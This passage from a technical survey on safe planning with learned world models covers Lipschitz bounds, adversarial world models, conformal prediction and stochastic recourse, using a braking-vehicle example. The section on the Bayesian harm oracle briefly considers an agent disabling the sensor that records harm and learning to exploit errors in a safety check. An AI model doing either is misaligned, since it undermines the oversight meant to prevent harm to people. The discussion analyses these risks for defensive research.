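where $\bar x$ is any input in the data. The second term is the known error there, and the first is the most that it could have grown on the way to $x$.

Suppose the vehicle's slipperiness sensor reads 0.2 on familiar floors and 0.5 on the unfamiliar one. The model's average stopping distance is wrong by at most 5 cm on familiar floors, and each rise of 0.1 in the reading adds at most 0.4 m to the error. The error on the new floor is then at most 1.25 m, which covers the real error of 1 m. But if the designer adds 1.25 m to the original margin, the vehicle brakes at 10.41 m and still hits the wall in 8% of stops, because the bound covers only the change in the average and the scatter has also doubled. Knuth and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that the true dynamics have no randomness.

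The example also assumes that the designer knows how fast the error can grow between the two floors, which can't be learned from records of familiar floors. Knuth and colleagues estimate $L$ only inside a trusted domain, made up of balls of radius $r$ around training points, and warn that it can be larger outside. They draw many batches of input pairs from this domain and calculate how steeply the error changes between the inputs in each pair. They then fit an extreme-value distribution to the steepest slopes from each batch to estimate the largest slope that could occur. With an added margin, the estimate is meant to be at least as large as the true maximum with probability 97.5%, though this probability is exact only as the batches become infinitely large.

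Let $\epsilon$ be the resulting error bound for the whole domain. The planner considers only states and controls within $r-\epsilon$ of a training point, so model error can't push the real system out of the domain. This requires $\epsilon < r$, which is possible only if the model is accurate enough and $L$ is below 1. The planner also checks that, according to the model, the controls can return the system to the planned path in one step. Each correction removes the previous deviation and leaves at most a new error of $\epsilon$, so the real path stays within $\epsilon$ of the plan however long it runs. The plan is safe if no obstacle is within $\epsilon$ of the planned path.

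The guarantee depends on estimates of three Lipschitz constants. Each estimate holds with probability 0.975, so the guarantee holds with probability $0.975^3$, or about 93%. The table shows the largest distance between the planned and actual paths in simulation, for this planner and for one that ignored the trusted domain.

| System | Guaranteed limit | Worst deviation, trusted domain | Worst deviation, no trusted domain |
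|---|---|---|---|
| Two-dimensional system | 0.215 | 0.199 | 15.2 |
| Simplified quadrotor | 0.134 | about 0.01 | 153 |

With obstacles added, the quadrotor had no collisions in 500 different plans. The two-dimensional system needed feedback. Without it, even plans inside the trusted domain had an average error of 12.8, as the system drifted to the edge of the domain and then diverged.

The one-step correction requires at least as many controls as state variables. The simplified quadrotor has six of each, but an ordinary quadrotor has only four rotors. The braking vehicle doesn't qualify either, since it has two state variables, position and speed, but only one control. The quadrotor model also needed nine million training samples, all collected near hovering flight, and planning took about 100 seconds, which is much too slow for a robot that replans several times a second.

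### An adversary in the world model

A world model's internal state usually has hundreds of dimensions with no physical units, so a designer can't say how much friction or wind a given change in it represents. In *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models*, Seo and Bajcsy (2026) train an adversary to choose the changes, using a neural network that alters the world model's predictions to make failure more likely. Their method, LUCID, keeps each altered prediction within a KL ball around the original and limits how far the predicted states can differ from the training data. Seo and Bajcsy set both limits by conformal prediction on held-out recordings.

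They add the adversary to the safety value from reachability analysis:

$$V(z)=\min\Big\{\ell(z),\;\max_a\,\min_{f\in\mathcal F(z,a)}\mathbb E_{z'\sim f}\,V(z')\Big\}.$$

The robot chooses the action $a$ with the highest value, assuming that the adversary responds with the worst prediction in the permitted set $\mathcal F$. In versions where the world model predicts normal distributions, the adversary is limited to normal distributions too. The same restriction reduced the KL braking distance from 19.9 m to 11.7 m.

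In one test by Seo and Bajcsy, a simulated car had to avoid an obstacle while a hidden disturbance pushed it off course. Because they knew the true dynamics, they could calculate which states were unsafe under the worst disturbance.

| Limits on the adversary | Unsafe states judged safe | Safe states judged unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| No adversary | 34% | 0% |
| Half the calibrated KL radius | 27% | 0.1% |
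| Calibrated limits | 7% | 2% |
| Twice the calibrated KL radius | 1% | 73% |
| Calibrated KL radius, no familiarity limit | 0% | 76% |

Doubling the radius made the filter reject most safe states, and halving it removed most of the protection. With the calibrated limits, the filter had a 2% failure rate in driving tests, compared with 22% for a filter without an adversary.

In a harder simulated task, a robot arm working from camera images had to tilt one block so that another slid off it onto a third. The sliding block's mass, friction and bounciness varied. One learned policy failed in 54% of runs, both on its own and with an ordinary safety filter. With LUCID, it failed in 19%, and its success rate rose from 44% to 73%. A filter that sampled several predictions and planned for the worst of them did little better than no filter, probably because a few samples rarely include the worst plausible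 outcome. Without the familiarity limit, the adversary could produce impossible falls, and the robot never completed the task and still failed in 43% of runs.

LUCID also helped when the physics never varied and the only uncertainty came from the camera's limited view and the model's own errors. In that test, the same kind of policy failed 56% of the time without a filter, 39% with an ordinary filter, and 18% with LUCID.

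LUCID cut the failure rate of safety filtering from 44% to 13% on a real robot arm that slid a fried egg from a spatula onto a plate. In a separate test, the robot sampled eight action sequences and chose the one with the best outcome under the adversary. It succeeded in 14 of 20 trials, up from 7 of 20.

These results mostly concern hidden conditions that the world model could learn about from its data. Seo and Bajcsy say that the adversary can't produce outcomes the model hasn't learned to represent. The familiarity limit restricts the adversary further. If all recorded stops were on dry floors, an 11 m stop would probably look implausible, so the adversary couldn't use it. UNISafe, the earlier filter from the same group, treats unfamiliar predictions as failures and tries to avoid them, while LUCID stops its adversary from using them.

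The adversary must also search well, because if it misses the worst outcome, a dangerous action looks safe. A bad search by the planner usually just produces a poor plan. Seo and Bajcsy can't guarantee that their training finds the worst case. The training also enforces the two limits only through penalties, so the adversary may sometimes exceed them.

### The worst theory that is still plausible

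An ambiguity set can also consist of rival explanations of the data. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) starts with a list of theories, gives each a prior probability, and updates these to posterior probabilities by Bayes' rule as observations arrive. An action is safe enough if its probability of harm is low under every theory that remains plausible.

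The definition of "plausible" comes from a fact about the true theory. The inverse of its posterior probability never rises in expectation, so it has at most a probability $\delta$ of ever reaching $1/\delta$ times its starting value. With probability at least $1-\delta$, then, the posterior probability of the true theory never falls below $\delta$ times its prior. Now rank the theories from most to least probable, and keep each one whose probability is at least $\alpha$ times the total for itself and all those above it. That total can't exceed 1. If $\alpha$ is less than $\delta$ times the true theory's prior, the true theory therefore stays in the set $I_\alpha$ of kept theories, and

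$$P(\text{harm}\mid\text{true theory})\;\le\;\max_{i\in I_\alpha}P(\text{harm}\mid\text{theory } i).$$

With probability at least $1-\delta$, this holds for every action at every time. The observations don't have to be independent, which matters because an agent's actions affect what it observes.

Suppose the vehicle has three theories about the floor, each with a prior of one third. A dry floor has a mean stopping distance of 8 m and a standard deviation of 0.5 m, a wet one 9 m and 1 m, and an icy one 12 m and 1 m. After a few test stops, their probabilities are 90%, 9% and 1%. With $\delta = 5\%$, $\alpha$ must be below 0.0167. At 0.016, the wet floor stays in the set and the icy one drops out, so a 1% limit on harm requires a stopping distance of 11.33 m. With $\delta = 1\%$, $\alpha$ must be below 0.0033, which keeps the icy floor in the set and raises the distance to 14.33 m. The overall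 risk of a stop could be as high as the sum of $\delta$ and the limit on harm, which is 6% when $\delta = 5\%$.

If the real floor isn't one of the three, the bound guarantees nothing. A longer list is more likely to include the real floor, but it leaves less prior probability for each theory. With a million equally likely theories and $\delta = 5\%$, $\alpha$ must be below 1 in 20 million, so a theory stays in the set until the evidence against it is overwhelming.

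Bengio and colleagues also prove a simpler result for independent observations from a fixed distribution. After enough data, the true risk is no higher than the risk under the theory with the largest product of posterior probability and predicted harm. The result doesn't specify how much data is enough.

Both rules were tested in a simulated game with ten possible actions. Each action's average reward depended on a hidden pattern of ten binary digits, which gave 1,024 possible theories. A reward above a certain threshold caused an explosion and ended the game, so the actions with the highest average rewards were also the most dangerous. With $\alpha$ near zero, the safety rule rejected almost every action, so explosions were rare and rewards were low. With $\alpha$ near 1, the agent often caused explosions. With values in between, the rule performed much like averaging the risk over all theories.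 A 95% guarantee would require $\alpha$ below 0.00005, at the very cautious end of this range.

Because the limit applies to each action separately, the risk adds up over a game of up to 25 steps. Even a rule that used the true theory had a high death rate when the limit was a 10% risk per action.

The guarantee also depends on how the system records harm. One theory might predict actual collisions, while another predicts the vehicle's bumper sensor reports. While the sensor works, both fit the data equally well, and a small enough $\alpha$ is very likely to keep both in the set. If the first theory counts tampering with the sensor as harm, the planner can reject the first action that would disable it. If the sensor failed undetected, however, the theory that predicts its faulty reports would fit the data better.

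Several problems make the method hard to use in practice. Some theories may fit any amount of data and still predict harm from harmless actions, and Bengio and colleagues have no bound on how much this would restrict an agent. The probabilities also can't be calculated exactly for realistic sets of theories, so they expect to estimate them with neural networks. Those estimates would contain errors that the agent proposing the actions might learn to exploit.

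## What does calibration on real outcomes guarantee?

Ambiguity sets and Lipschitz bounds protect the vehicle only if they are the right size, which the designer often can't determine from records from familiar floors. Conformal prediction sets the size from measured errors. The designer runs the real system on cases not used in training, records how far off each prediction was, and uses one of the largest errors as the safety margin. This works for any model, however inaccurate, and for any distribution of errors.

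### The rank of a new error

Suppose the vehicle makes $n$ calibration stops. Each one gives an error, the actual stopping distance minus the predicted one, and the next stop will give one more. These $n+1$ errors are exchangeable if reordering them would not change their joint distribution, as when all the stops are independent and made under the same conditions. The new error is then equally likely to be the smallest, the second smallest, and so on up to the largest. It is therefore among the $k$ smallest with probability $k/(n+1)$, and ties can only raise this figure. For a risk of at most $\alpha$, the designer sorts the calibration errors and takes the one in position

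$$k=\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$$

as the margin. The new error exceeds it with probability at most $\alpha$.

With 99 stops and a 1% risk, $k$ is 99, so the margin is the largest error. On the familiar floors, the vehicle then typically brakes about 9.2 m from the wall. This is close to the 9.16 m from the Gaussian formula, but it doesn't require assuming a normal distribution. If the vehicle makes its 99 calibration stops on the unfamiliar floor, the errors include the missing metre and the wider scatter. It then brakes about 11.5 m from the wall, slightly more than the 11.33 m it needs. The model still predicts 8 m, and the margin adds the other 3.5 m or so.

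With fewer than 99 stops, $k$ would be larger than $n$, so no recorded error would be large enough and the only valid bound would be infinite. A limit on a whole run needs more data, because each step gets only a share of the risk. If a designer allows a 5% risk over 40 steps and splits it equally by the union bound, each step gets 0.125%, and a finite bound needs at least 799 calibration cases. With exactly 799 cases, the margin is the largest recorded error, so one odd recording can determine it.

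The designer can instead score each run by its largest error and treat the run as one case. A 5% risk then requires 19 runs. At 40 steps each, that is 760 steps, only slightly fewer than the 799 needed when each step is a case. But scoring whole runs requires a weaker assumption about the data, because only the runs have to be exchangeable with each other. Neighbouring steps in a run tend to have similar errors, so it is hard to defend treating 799 steps from 20 runs as exchangeable with a step from a new run.

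### What the percentage averages over

The 1% is an average over all the calibration sets that the designer might have drawn. A set that happens to contain no long stops gives too small a margin. With 99 stops, the probability that the true risk is above 1% is $0.99^{99}$, or about 37%, and the probability that it is above 3% is 5%. To be 95% confident that the risk is no higher than 1%, the designer needs 299 stops, the same number as in the scenario approach.

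Some methods for planning with conformal prediction build this confidence into the margin. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman et al., 2025) replaces $\alpha$ with the smaller $\alpha-\sqrt{\ln(1/\delta)/2n}$, where $\delta$ is the permitted probability of an unlucky calibration set. The formula is simple but cautious, and needs about 15,000 stops for a 1% risk with 95% confidence.

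The guarantee also holds only on average across situations. Suppose 2% of stops are on the unfamiliar floor, both in calibration and in use. With a large calibration set, the vehicle brakes at about 9.38 m and hits the wall in 1% of all stops, as guaranteed. But the risk is 0.3% on familiar floors and 35% on the unfamiliar one.

### A margin that covers every plan

A planner chooses its plan after calibration, and its search may lead to a plan on which the model is unusually wrong. Natraj, Sinopoli and Kantaros (2026), in *Conformal Constraint Tightening for Chance-Constrained Motion Planning with Unknown Dynamics*, address this by scoring planning problems instead of plans. A problem $\mathcal M$ consists of a layout of obstacles, a starting state, a goal region and a time limit. Let $\mathcal U(\mathcal M)$ be the set of all control sequences that solve it according to the model. The score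 is the largest gap that any of them produces between the predicted state $\hat x_t$ and the real state $x_t$:

$$R(\mathcal M)=\sup_{u\in\,\mathcal U(\mathcal M)}\;\max_t\;\|x_t-\hat x_t\|.$$

Conformal prediction computes a radius $q$ from the scores of the calibration problems. For a new problem from the same distribution, with probability at least $1-\alpha$, every plan that works in the model stays within $q$ of its predicted path.

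The planner then shrinks the free space and the goal region by $q$ and solves this stricter problem with the model. Any solution also solves the original problem in the model, so the score covers it. If the gap is no larger than $q$, the real robot avoids the obstacles and reaches the goal. More searching does not weaken the bound, because it already allows for the worst plan the planner could find.

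But nobody can execute every plan in $\mathcal U(\mathcal M)$. Natraj and colleagues approximate the worst case with ten plans per problem, all from the planner RRT, which grows a tree of random motions until one reaches the goal. The largest gap among those ten plans can't exceed the true worst case and may be well below it. An underestimate may do little harm with RRT, because its next plan will probably resemble the ten. A planner that optimises harder, such as CEM, could find a plan with a larger gap, and the guarantee would no longer apply.

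The experiments tested the method in simulation, on square maps with five randomly placed obstacles. One system was a vehicle that moved 5% to 20% more slowly than its model assumed. The other was a quadrotor flying in a vertical plane under random disturbances, with a neural network trained on undisturbed flight. Each version had 100 calibration problems and 100 test problems, and the target probability ranged from 30% to 90%.

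The share of plans that stayed within the radius always exceeded the target. On the quadrotor, the share that reached the goal without a collision rose from about 80% at the 30% target to 100% at the 90% target. Without a margin, it was about 55%. Success at the lowest target was well above 30% partly because a robot can leave the radius without hitting anything. The radius also covers the worst of ten plans, while the test executes only one.

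These rates count only the problems for which the planner found a plan, but the guarantee covers all problems. A larger margin leaves more problems unsolved. If the planner solved only half of them, a 10% failure probability over all problems could mean 20% of the executed plans fail. The quadrotor results show no sign of this, though 100 test problems are too few to confirm a very low failure rate. The probability also holds over the distribution of problems and not for each task, as Natraj and colleagues point out, so a robot could fail every time on one rare kind of map.

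Calibration takes 1,000 real runs per system, all using plans with no margin. In the tests, about 45% of such plans failed on the quadrotor. A designer could avoid most of the damage by doing the calibration runs in open space, because the gap doesn't depend on the obstacles as long as the robot touches nothing.

### Tubes in a learned latent space

A single radius is larger than necessary where the model is accurate, and it can't be measured in metres if the model has no physical coordinates. *Pixels to Proofs* (Nath, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2026) presents SLS², a method that plans directly from camera images. In the tasks with safety limits, its world model compresses each image into 5 or 12 numbers. The model's internal state consists of these numbers and their change since the previous image.

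Nath and colleagues first calibrate the one-step error $e$ in this state with the score

$$r=e^\top\,\Sigma(s,u)^{-1}\,e,$$

where $\Sigma$ is an estimate of how errors spread for state $s$ and control $u$. An error therefore counts for more in a direction where errors are usually small. For a plan of $T$ steps and a total failure probability $\delta$, they set the threshold at a risk of $\delta/T$ per step. All errors with scores below the threshold form an ellipsoid. In one of the three tasks, a neural network adjusts its shape to the situation. In the other two, the shape is fixed.

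The planner then works out how such errors would spread. If $\zeta_k$ is the planned state at step $k$, the real state is

$$s_k=\zeta_k+\sum_{j<k}\Phi_{k,j}\,w_j,\qquad \|w_j\|\le 1.$$

Each $w_j$ is a possible error at step $j$. The matrix $\Phi_{k,j}$ scales this error to the calibrated ellipsoid and gives its effect on step $k$ after feedback has partly corrected it. All the states that the errors could produce form a tube around the plan. The planner chooses the plan and the feedback together so that the whole tube satisfies the safety limit.

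A classifier labels which internal states satisfy the limit. Conformal prediction on held-out images of violations also sets the classifier's threshold, so that at most a chosen share of violations is classified as safe. The tube must also stay within a familiar region, an ellipsoid that contains 90% of the calibration states.

According to the theorem, the real internal state and the controls stay within their tubes for all $T$ steps with probability at least $1-\delta$. The proof assumes that the score at each step of the real run is exchangeable with the calibration scores. By the union bound, all $T$ errors then stay within their ellipsoids with probability at least $1-\delta$. The proof also assumes that the ellipsoids used in planning contain the ellipsoids at the states the robot actually reaches, and that the feedback keeps the system in the tube for every error the planning ellipsoids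 allow. The planner meets this last condition only approximately, because it uses a linear approximation of the model and, to save time, improves each plan only once before acting.

The theorem does not account for the classifier's own error rate. It covers a single plan of 5 or 10 steps, so the permitted risk adds up as the robot replans. Nath and colleagues set the permitted miscoverage at 10% for two tasks but at 40% for the third, a rope task, so the theorem guarantees little for that task.

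The simulated tests had 35 start-goal combinations per task. The table shows the share of runs without a violation. The planner without tubes plans within the same limit and the same familiar region, but leaves no room for model error.

| Task and limit | SLS² | No tubes | No safety limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher: keep a joint out of a range of angles | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Cube: keep the gripper below 9 cm | 94% | 31% | 0% |
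| Rope: move a rope over a bump without touching it | 100% | 69% | 54% |

SLS² also reached the goal in at least 89% of runs on every task. The tubes account for most of the gain in safety. Removing the familiar region from the planner without tubes lowered its safety rate from 31% to 25% on Cube but raised it from 69% to 78% on Rope. A learned reachability filter, the type that UNISafe extends, kept the robot safe in 100%, 0% and 37% of runs.

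The differences on Cube and Rope are too large to be chance, but there were too few runs to establish a low violation rate. At 95% confidence, 35 safe runs out of 35 are compatible with a violation rate of about 8%, and the two violations on Cube are compatible with a rate of up to 19%. Nath and colleagues also moved a real rope with two robot arms, but that experiment used the planner without tubes or a safety limit.

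### When the planner decides where the errors occur

In its main text, *Pixels to Proofs* describes the calibration data as held out from training, but in its appendix it describes them as coming from the same expert runs that trained the models. If any transitions were used for both training and calibration, the measured errors would be too small. A bigger problem is that the theorem requires errors from the planner's own runs, but the calibration runs were made by an expert or a scripted controller.

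A planner can change its errors by changing where it goes. Suppose 2% of calibration stops are on the unfamiliar floor and the vehicle brakes at 9.38 m, which gives an overall collision risk of 1%. A shortcut crosses the unfamiliar floor, and the model predicts no extra danger there. If the planner uses the shortcut more, so that 20% of stops are on that floor, the collision risk rises to about 7%. If it always takes the shortcut, the risk is 35%. The errors are no longer exchangeable with the calibration errors, even though neither floor has changed.

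*Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) makes the same objection in general terms. A conformal bound can hold for any fixed policy, but using such bounds to select a policy makes the choice depend on the data, which "nullifies coverage guarantees". The selection favours policies whose risk is underestimated, as in the optimizer's curse.

Keeping the plan in a familiar region ensures that each state resembles calibration states, but it doesn't restore exchangeability, because the robot may visit some kinds of states more often than they appear in the calibration data. Suppose that 1% of the calibration errors exceed the bound, all in one small part of the region. If the planner often sends the robot there, perhaps because the model predicts better outcomes than actually occur, errors above the bound could occur at almost every step.

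People can also react to the planner. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues describe a car that calibrates its predictions of pedestrians while driving slowly. The prediction errors are small, so the car leaves less room and drives faster. Pedestrians then behave differently, and the errors measured at low speed no longer apply. If the car recalibrates, its margin changes, which changes its driving again.

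### Calibrating on the planner's own runs

One response is to collect the calibration errors while running the actual planner, with starts and goals like those it will face later. These errors are then plausibly exchangeable with later ones, provided the planner keeps the safety margin it used during collection. But calibration produces a new margin, which changes the plans, and the guarantee covers only plans made with the old margin. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) therefore adds an offset to the measured threshold before applying it to the next policy.

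Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues calculate a similar offset for the car. It starts with a radius around each pedestrian's predicted path that is known to be safe, such as 2 m. It drives with this radius for one episode and measures the errors. For the next episode, it combines the measured radius with an allowance for the pedestrians' reaction to the change in its driving. If $y_t(\pi)$ is a pedestrian's position when the car follows the control sequence $\pi$, the allowance comes from

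$$\max_t\|y_t(\pi_{\text{new}})-y_t(\pi_{\text{old}})\|\;\le\;\beta\,\|\pi_{\text{new}}-\pi_{\text{old}}\|.$$

Suppose a change of 1 m/s² in the car's acceleration can move a pedestrian by at most 0.5 m. If the errors were within 1.2 m and the next plan changes the acceleration by no more than 0.2 m/s², a radius of 1.3 m is enough. The car can then gradually leave less room, without jumping to a policy it has never tested.

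The designer has to know in advance how strongly the pedestrian responds to the car, because the constant $\beta$ depends on it. The response may also be abrupt. A slightly faster car could make someone wait at the kerb instead of crossing, which would move their path by several metres. A $\beta$ large enough to cover this would allow only tiny changes in driving.

### Reweighting old outcomes

A second reply is to correct the calibration data for the change in behaviour. Prinster and colleagues start from a policy $\pi_0$ that is known to be safe and use its records to estimate the risk of a new policy $\pi$:

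$$\mathbb E_{\pi}[\ell]\;=\;\mathbb E_{\pi_0}\!\left[\frac{\pi(a\mid x)}{\pi_0(a\mid x)}\,\ell\right].$$

Here $\ell$ is 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise, and the ratio compares how likely the two policies are to take action $a$ in situation $x$. The agent knows its own action probabilities, even though it doesn't know how the world will respond to an action.

Suppose that 20 of 1,000 recorded runs took the shortcut. Seven of those 20 ended in a collision, as did three of the other 980. A new policy would take the shortcut 20% of the time, ten times as often as in the recorded runs. Each recorded shortcut run therefore gets a weight of 10, and each other run a weight of about 0.82. The estimated collision risk is 7.2%, so a 1% limit rules the policy out.

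To avoid selecting a lucky estimate, the method limits how large the ratio can be. It accepts a limit only if the estimated loss, plus an allowance for the unseen test case, stays within the permitted level at that limit and at every stricter one. A policy with a low estimate is therefore rejected if a more cautious policy has failed. Prinster and colleagues prove that the expected loss stays within the permitted level, under conditions on how smooth the losses are and how much one calibration case can affect the result. *High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning* (2026) objects that this guarantee is also an average, so the risk for a particular calibration set may be higher.

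The method needs records of the actions in question. If the safe policy never crossed the unfamiliar floor, there is no data to reweight, and the limit on the ratio keeps the new policy off that floor. Long plans are also difficult because the ratios multiply across actions. If the new policy is 10% more likely than the old one to take each of 40 actions in a run, the run's weight is $1.1^{40}$, or about 45, and a few runs dominate the estimate. Many planners also don't assign probabilities to actions, because they always execute the best plan they find. Prinster and colleagues tested the method on medical question answering, the choice of experiments, and molecular design, where each round involves one decision rather than a long sequence of movements.

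For robots, Srinivasan, Leeman and Chou (2026), in *Safety Beyond the Training Data*, weight each calibration error by its distance from the planned state and control. An error at distance $d$ gets a weight proportional to $\rho^{d}$, with $\rho$ between 0 and 1, so nearby errors count most. If the errors are independent, the conformal bound holds with probability at least

$$1-\alpha-2\sum_i \tilde w_i\,d_{TV}(S_i,S_{\text{new}}),$$

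where $\tilde w_i$ are the weights, scaled so that together with the weight of the new case they add up to 1. The total-variation distance $d_{TV}$ is the largest difference between the probabilities that two score distributions give to the same event. Srinivasan and colleagues assume that this distance grows gradually as one moves away from the data.

The braking example shows that the guarantee can disappear when no relevant data are nearby. The total-variation distance between the errors on the two floors is 0.55. If all the recorded stops are on familiar floors, those stops must carry at least 99% of the weight for the bound to be finite at a 1% risk. The formula then subtracts more than 1 from the probability, so it gives no guarantee. Smaller weights would make the bound infinite, but the planner could at least tell from this that it lacks data.

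In one test, a simulated car entered a region where the dynamics differed from its training data. Its prediction errors at first exceeded the calibrated bound and came back within it only as new errors arrived from the run. The bound adapted faster with fewer old calibration points, probably because they diluted the new ones less. In another test, with an obstacle and two separate training regions, the car made ten runs with each planner. It failed twice without a margin, once with a fixed margin, and never with the full method. A quadcopter succeeded in eight of ten runs, compared with four of ten without a margin. Ten runs per planner are too few to measure a low risk of failure.

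The guarantee also weakens with each new plan. Srinivasan and colleagues allow a miss probability of 0.67% per step and add it up over the first step of each successive plan. After 150 plans the sum reaches 100%, so the bound no longer guarantees anything, even if the data fit perfectly.

### Adjusting the margin during the run

Adaptive conformal inference, introduced by Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès in 2021, needs no exchangeability. It changes the margin after every step according to whether the last error exceeded it. The method keeps a working miss rate $\alpha_t$, which sets the margin, and updates it by

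$$\alpha_{t+1}=\alpha_t+\lambda(\alpha-\text{err}_t),$$

where $\text{err}_t$ is 1 after a miss and 0 otherwise. A miss lowers $\alpha_t$ and so tends to enlarge the next margin, while a run of correct bounds lets it shrink.

The working rate can't drift far. Below zero, the margin is infinite, so no misses occur and the rate rises again. Above one, every step counts as a miss, and the rate falls. The total change over $T$ steps is $\lambda T$ times the difference between the target and the actual share of misses, so this difference must be small in a long run:

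$$\Big|\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^T\text{err}_t-\alpha\Big|\;\le\;\frac{\max(\alpha,1-\alpha)+\lambda}{\lambda T}.$$

This bound holds for any sequence of errors, even one chosen by an adversary. With a target of 20% and $\lambda=0.05$, the right side is $17/T$, so up to 37% of the first 100 steps could be misses. At 15 steps per second, the limit takes almost two minutes to come within one percentage point of the target. The bound limits only how often misses occur, not when, so they could all occur while the robot is close to an obstacle.

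*When World Models Lie* (Cao and Bansal, 2026) uses the method in a safety filter. At each step, the filter compares the internal state the world model predicted with the one the model infers from the new observation. Recent errors set the radius of a ball around the next prediction, and the filter searches this ball for the state with the lowest safety value. If that value is too low, the filter overrides the planned action, as UNISafe does.

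Cao and Bansal cap the radius because a very large ball would include states that make no physical sense. With a cap, the margin can't become infinite, so the long-run bound no longer holds on its own. They restore a weaker bound by setting the cap with conformal prediction on whole trajectories, which again requires exchangeability. With the settings from their tests on a real robot, the theorem guarantees, with probability at least 75%, that the fraction of steps that are misses is at most $0.45 + 17/T$, where $T$ is the number of steps. A miss is a prediction error larger than the radius, and it may not lead to a violation.

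The method did better in practice than this bound might suggest. In one simulation, a car entered a slippery zone where it moved 1.5 times as fast as in training. UNISafe's disagreement score stayed below its threshold until the car crashed. With the adaptive filter, the measured error rose as soon as the car entered the zone, and the filter steered the car away from the obstacle.

A simulated robot arm then had to put a globe on a shelf without knocking over a vase. Under ordinary conditions, the adaptive filter had the fewest failures and a success rate similar to the others'. When Cao and Bansal disturbed the model's timing or delayed its observations, the adaptive filter had the highest success rate. UNISafe had fewer failures than the adaptive filter in those tests but often stalled.

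In 480 runs, a real robot arm replayed recorded attempts to throw a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. Each filter was tested on 20 failed and 20 successful attempts per condition. When the filters received images that were ten steps old, the adaptive filter rescued twice as many failed throws as the next best filter. The replays followed fixed motions, so they don't show how a planner would respond to the filter.

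Cao and Bansal state that their method is reactive and gives no formal safety guarantee. They also note that the filter can break exchangeability because its recovery actions may be missing from the calibration data.

A measured error helps only if it appears while the robot can still act on it. The car's error appeared when it entered the slippery zone, with the obstacle still ahead. The braking vehicle's error appears only once it brakes, when it may already be too late. Briefly testing the brakes 20 m from the wall could reveal the slippery floor while there is still room to stop.

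## What does recourse add to a plan?

Testing the brakes 20 m from the wall helps only if the vehicle can still respond to a bad result. Researchers in stochastic optimisation call this response recourse. The original plan provides for it, but the vehicle chooses it only after learning more. In the simplest case described by the NEOS Guide, an online reference on optimisation, you make a choice today, a random event happens overnight, and tomorrow you correct any problems it caused.

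George Dantzig and Martin Beale introduced the idea separately in 1955. In *Linear Programming under Uncertainty*, Dantzig divided activities into stages. A planner has to fix only the first-stage quantities in advance, since the later ones depend on demands that nobody knows yet. Shapiro (2021), in *Topics in Stochastic Programming*, writes the linear two-stage problem as

$$\min_{x}\; c^\top x+\mathbb E\big[Q(x,\xi)\big],\qquad Q(x,\xi)=\min_{y\ge 0}\big\{q^\top y \;:\; Tx+Wy=h\big\}.$$

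Here $x$ is the decision taken now, at a cost of $c$ per unit, and $y$ is the later correction, at a cost of $q$ per unit. Together, the two decisions must satisfy $Tx+Wy=h$. The random quantity $\xi$ contains the uncertain entries of $q$, $T$ and $h$, and sometimes $W$. The planner chooses $x$ before seeing $\xi$ and $y$ afterwards, and it adds the average cost of the best correction to the cost of $x$.

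### A plan with an emergency brake

In a simplified braking case, a vehicle stops in 8 m with probability 0.9 and in 10 m with probability 0.1. Once it has measured its wheels slipping, it can apply an emergency brake that shortens the stop by 2 m. The penalty is 1 point for each metre of early braking and 5 points for each use of the emergency brake.

Without the emergency brake, the vehicle has to start braking 10 m from the wall to be safe on both floors, at a cost of 10. With it, the vehicle can start braking at 8 m and use the emergency brake only if the floor turns out to be slippery, which adds 5 to the cost. If the probability of a slippery floor is 0.1, the expected cost is $8+0.1\times5=8.5$. For a probability $p$, it is $8+5p$, so braking at 8 m is better when $p$ is below 0.4.

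If the emergency brake fails one time in ten, the vehicle hits the wall in $0.1\times0.1=1\%$ of stops. The one-in-ten figure has to come from tests on slippery floors, because the vehicle uses the emergency brake only there. A brake that almost always works on dry floors might fail half the time on slippery ones, which would raise the risk to 5%.

Suppose that the vehicle meets a floor that the model doesn't include, where an ordinary stop takes 11 m. If it started braking at 8 m, it would collide even with the emergency brake, which covers stopping distances only up to 10 m from there. Starting at 10 m would prevent the collision, because the vehicle would still have its emergency brake in reserve and could cope with stopping distances of up to 12 m. The plan that brakes at 8 m scores 1.5 points better, but it relies on the emergency brake for a floor in the model, so it has no reserve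 for a floor that takes longer to stop on. The planner gives the lost reserve no value, since no floor in the model needs more than 10 m.

### Does a correction always exist?

In the linear problem, a correction exists exactly when $h-Tx$ is in $\{Wy : y\ge0\}$, the set of everything the available corrections can achieve. For the vehicle, this means the stopping distance exceeds the braking distance by at most 2 m.

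A problem has complete recourse if some correction exists after any first decision and any outcome. It has relatively complete recourse if this is true for every first decision the first-stage limits permit. Dantzig used the word "complete" but assumed the weaker condition. With the two known floors, a rule that the vehicle must start braking at 8 m or earlier gives relatively complete recourse. A rule that allowed 7 m would not, because the emergency brake would then cover only 9 m.

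By convention, an outcome with no available correction has infinite cost, so even a one-in-a-million chance of such an outcome makes a plan inadmissible. But Shapiro points out that a planner's samples may never include one. Ten thousand simulated stops would have only about a 1% chance of including it.

*On sample average approximation for two-stage stochastic programs without relatively complete recourse* (Chen and Luedtke, 2019) studies problems where a plan may have no feasible correction. Chen and Luedtke define a plan's recourse likelihood as the probability that it has one. For linear problems, they prove that the chance of choosing a plan with a recourse likelihood below $1-\varepsilon$ falls exponentially as the number of samples grows.

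They also describe an earlier result that applies to a fixed list of $M$ candidate plans, with no need for convexity. If the planner draws

$$N\;\ge\;\frac1\varepsilon\ln\frac{M}{\beta}$$

samples, then with probability at least $1-\beta$, every plan that has a correction in all the samples also has a recourse likelihood of at least $1-\varepsilon$. For 1,000 plans, $\varepsilon=1\%$ and $\beta$ of one in a million, this takes 2,073 samples, compared with 1,382 for a single plan. The bound covers whichever plan the search picks from the list, but it doesn't cover CEM if the planner uses the same samples to generate new candidates.

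A correction tends to differ from what the agent usually does, so a planner that relies on a world model may also predict the correction's effects poorly. *Back on Track* uses a short planning horizon to find corrections to an existing controller, and adds recordings of free play to the training data because the controller's own runs cover too few actions. If the vehicle's records contain no emergency stops, the estimate that braking saves 2 m is an extrapolation.

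### Decisions that use only what is known

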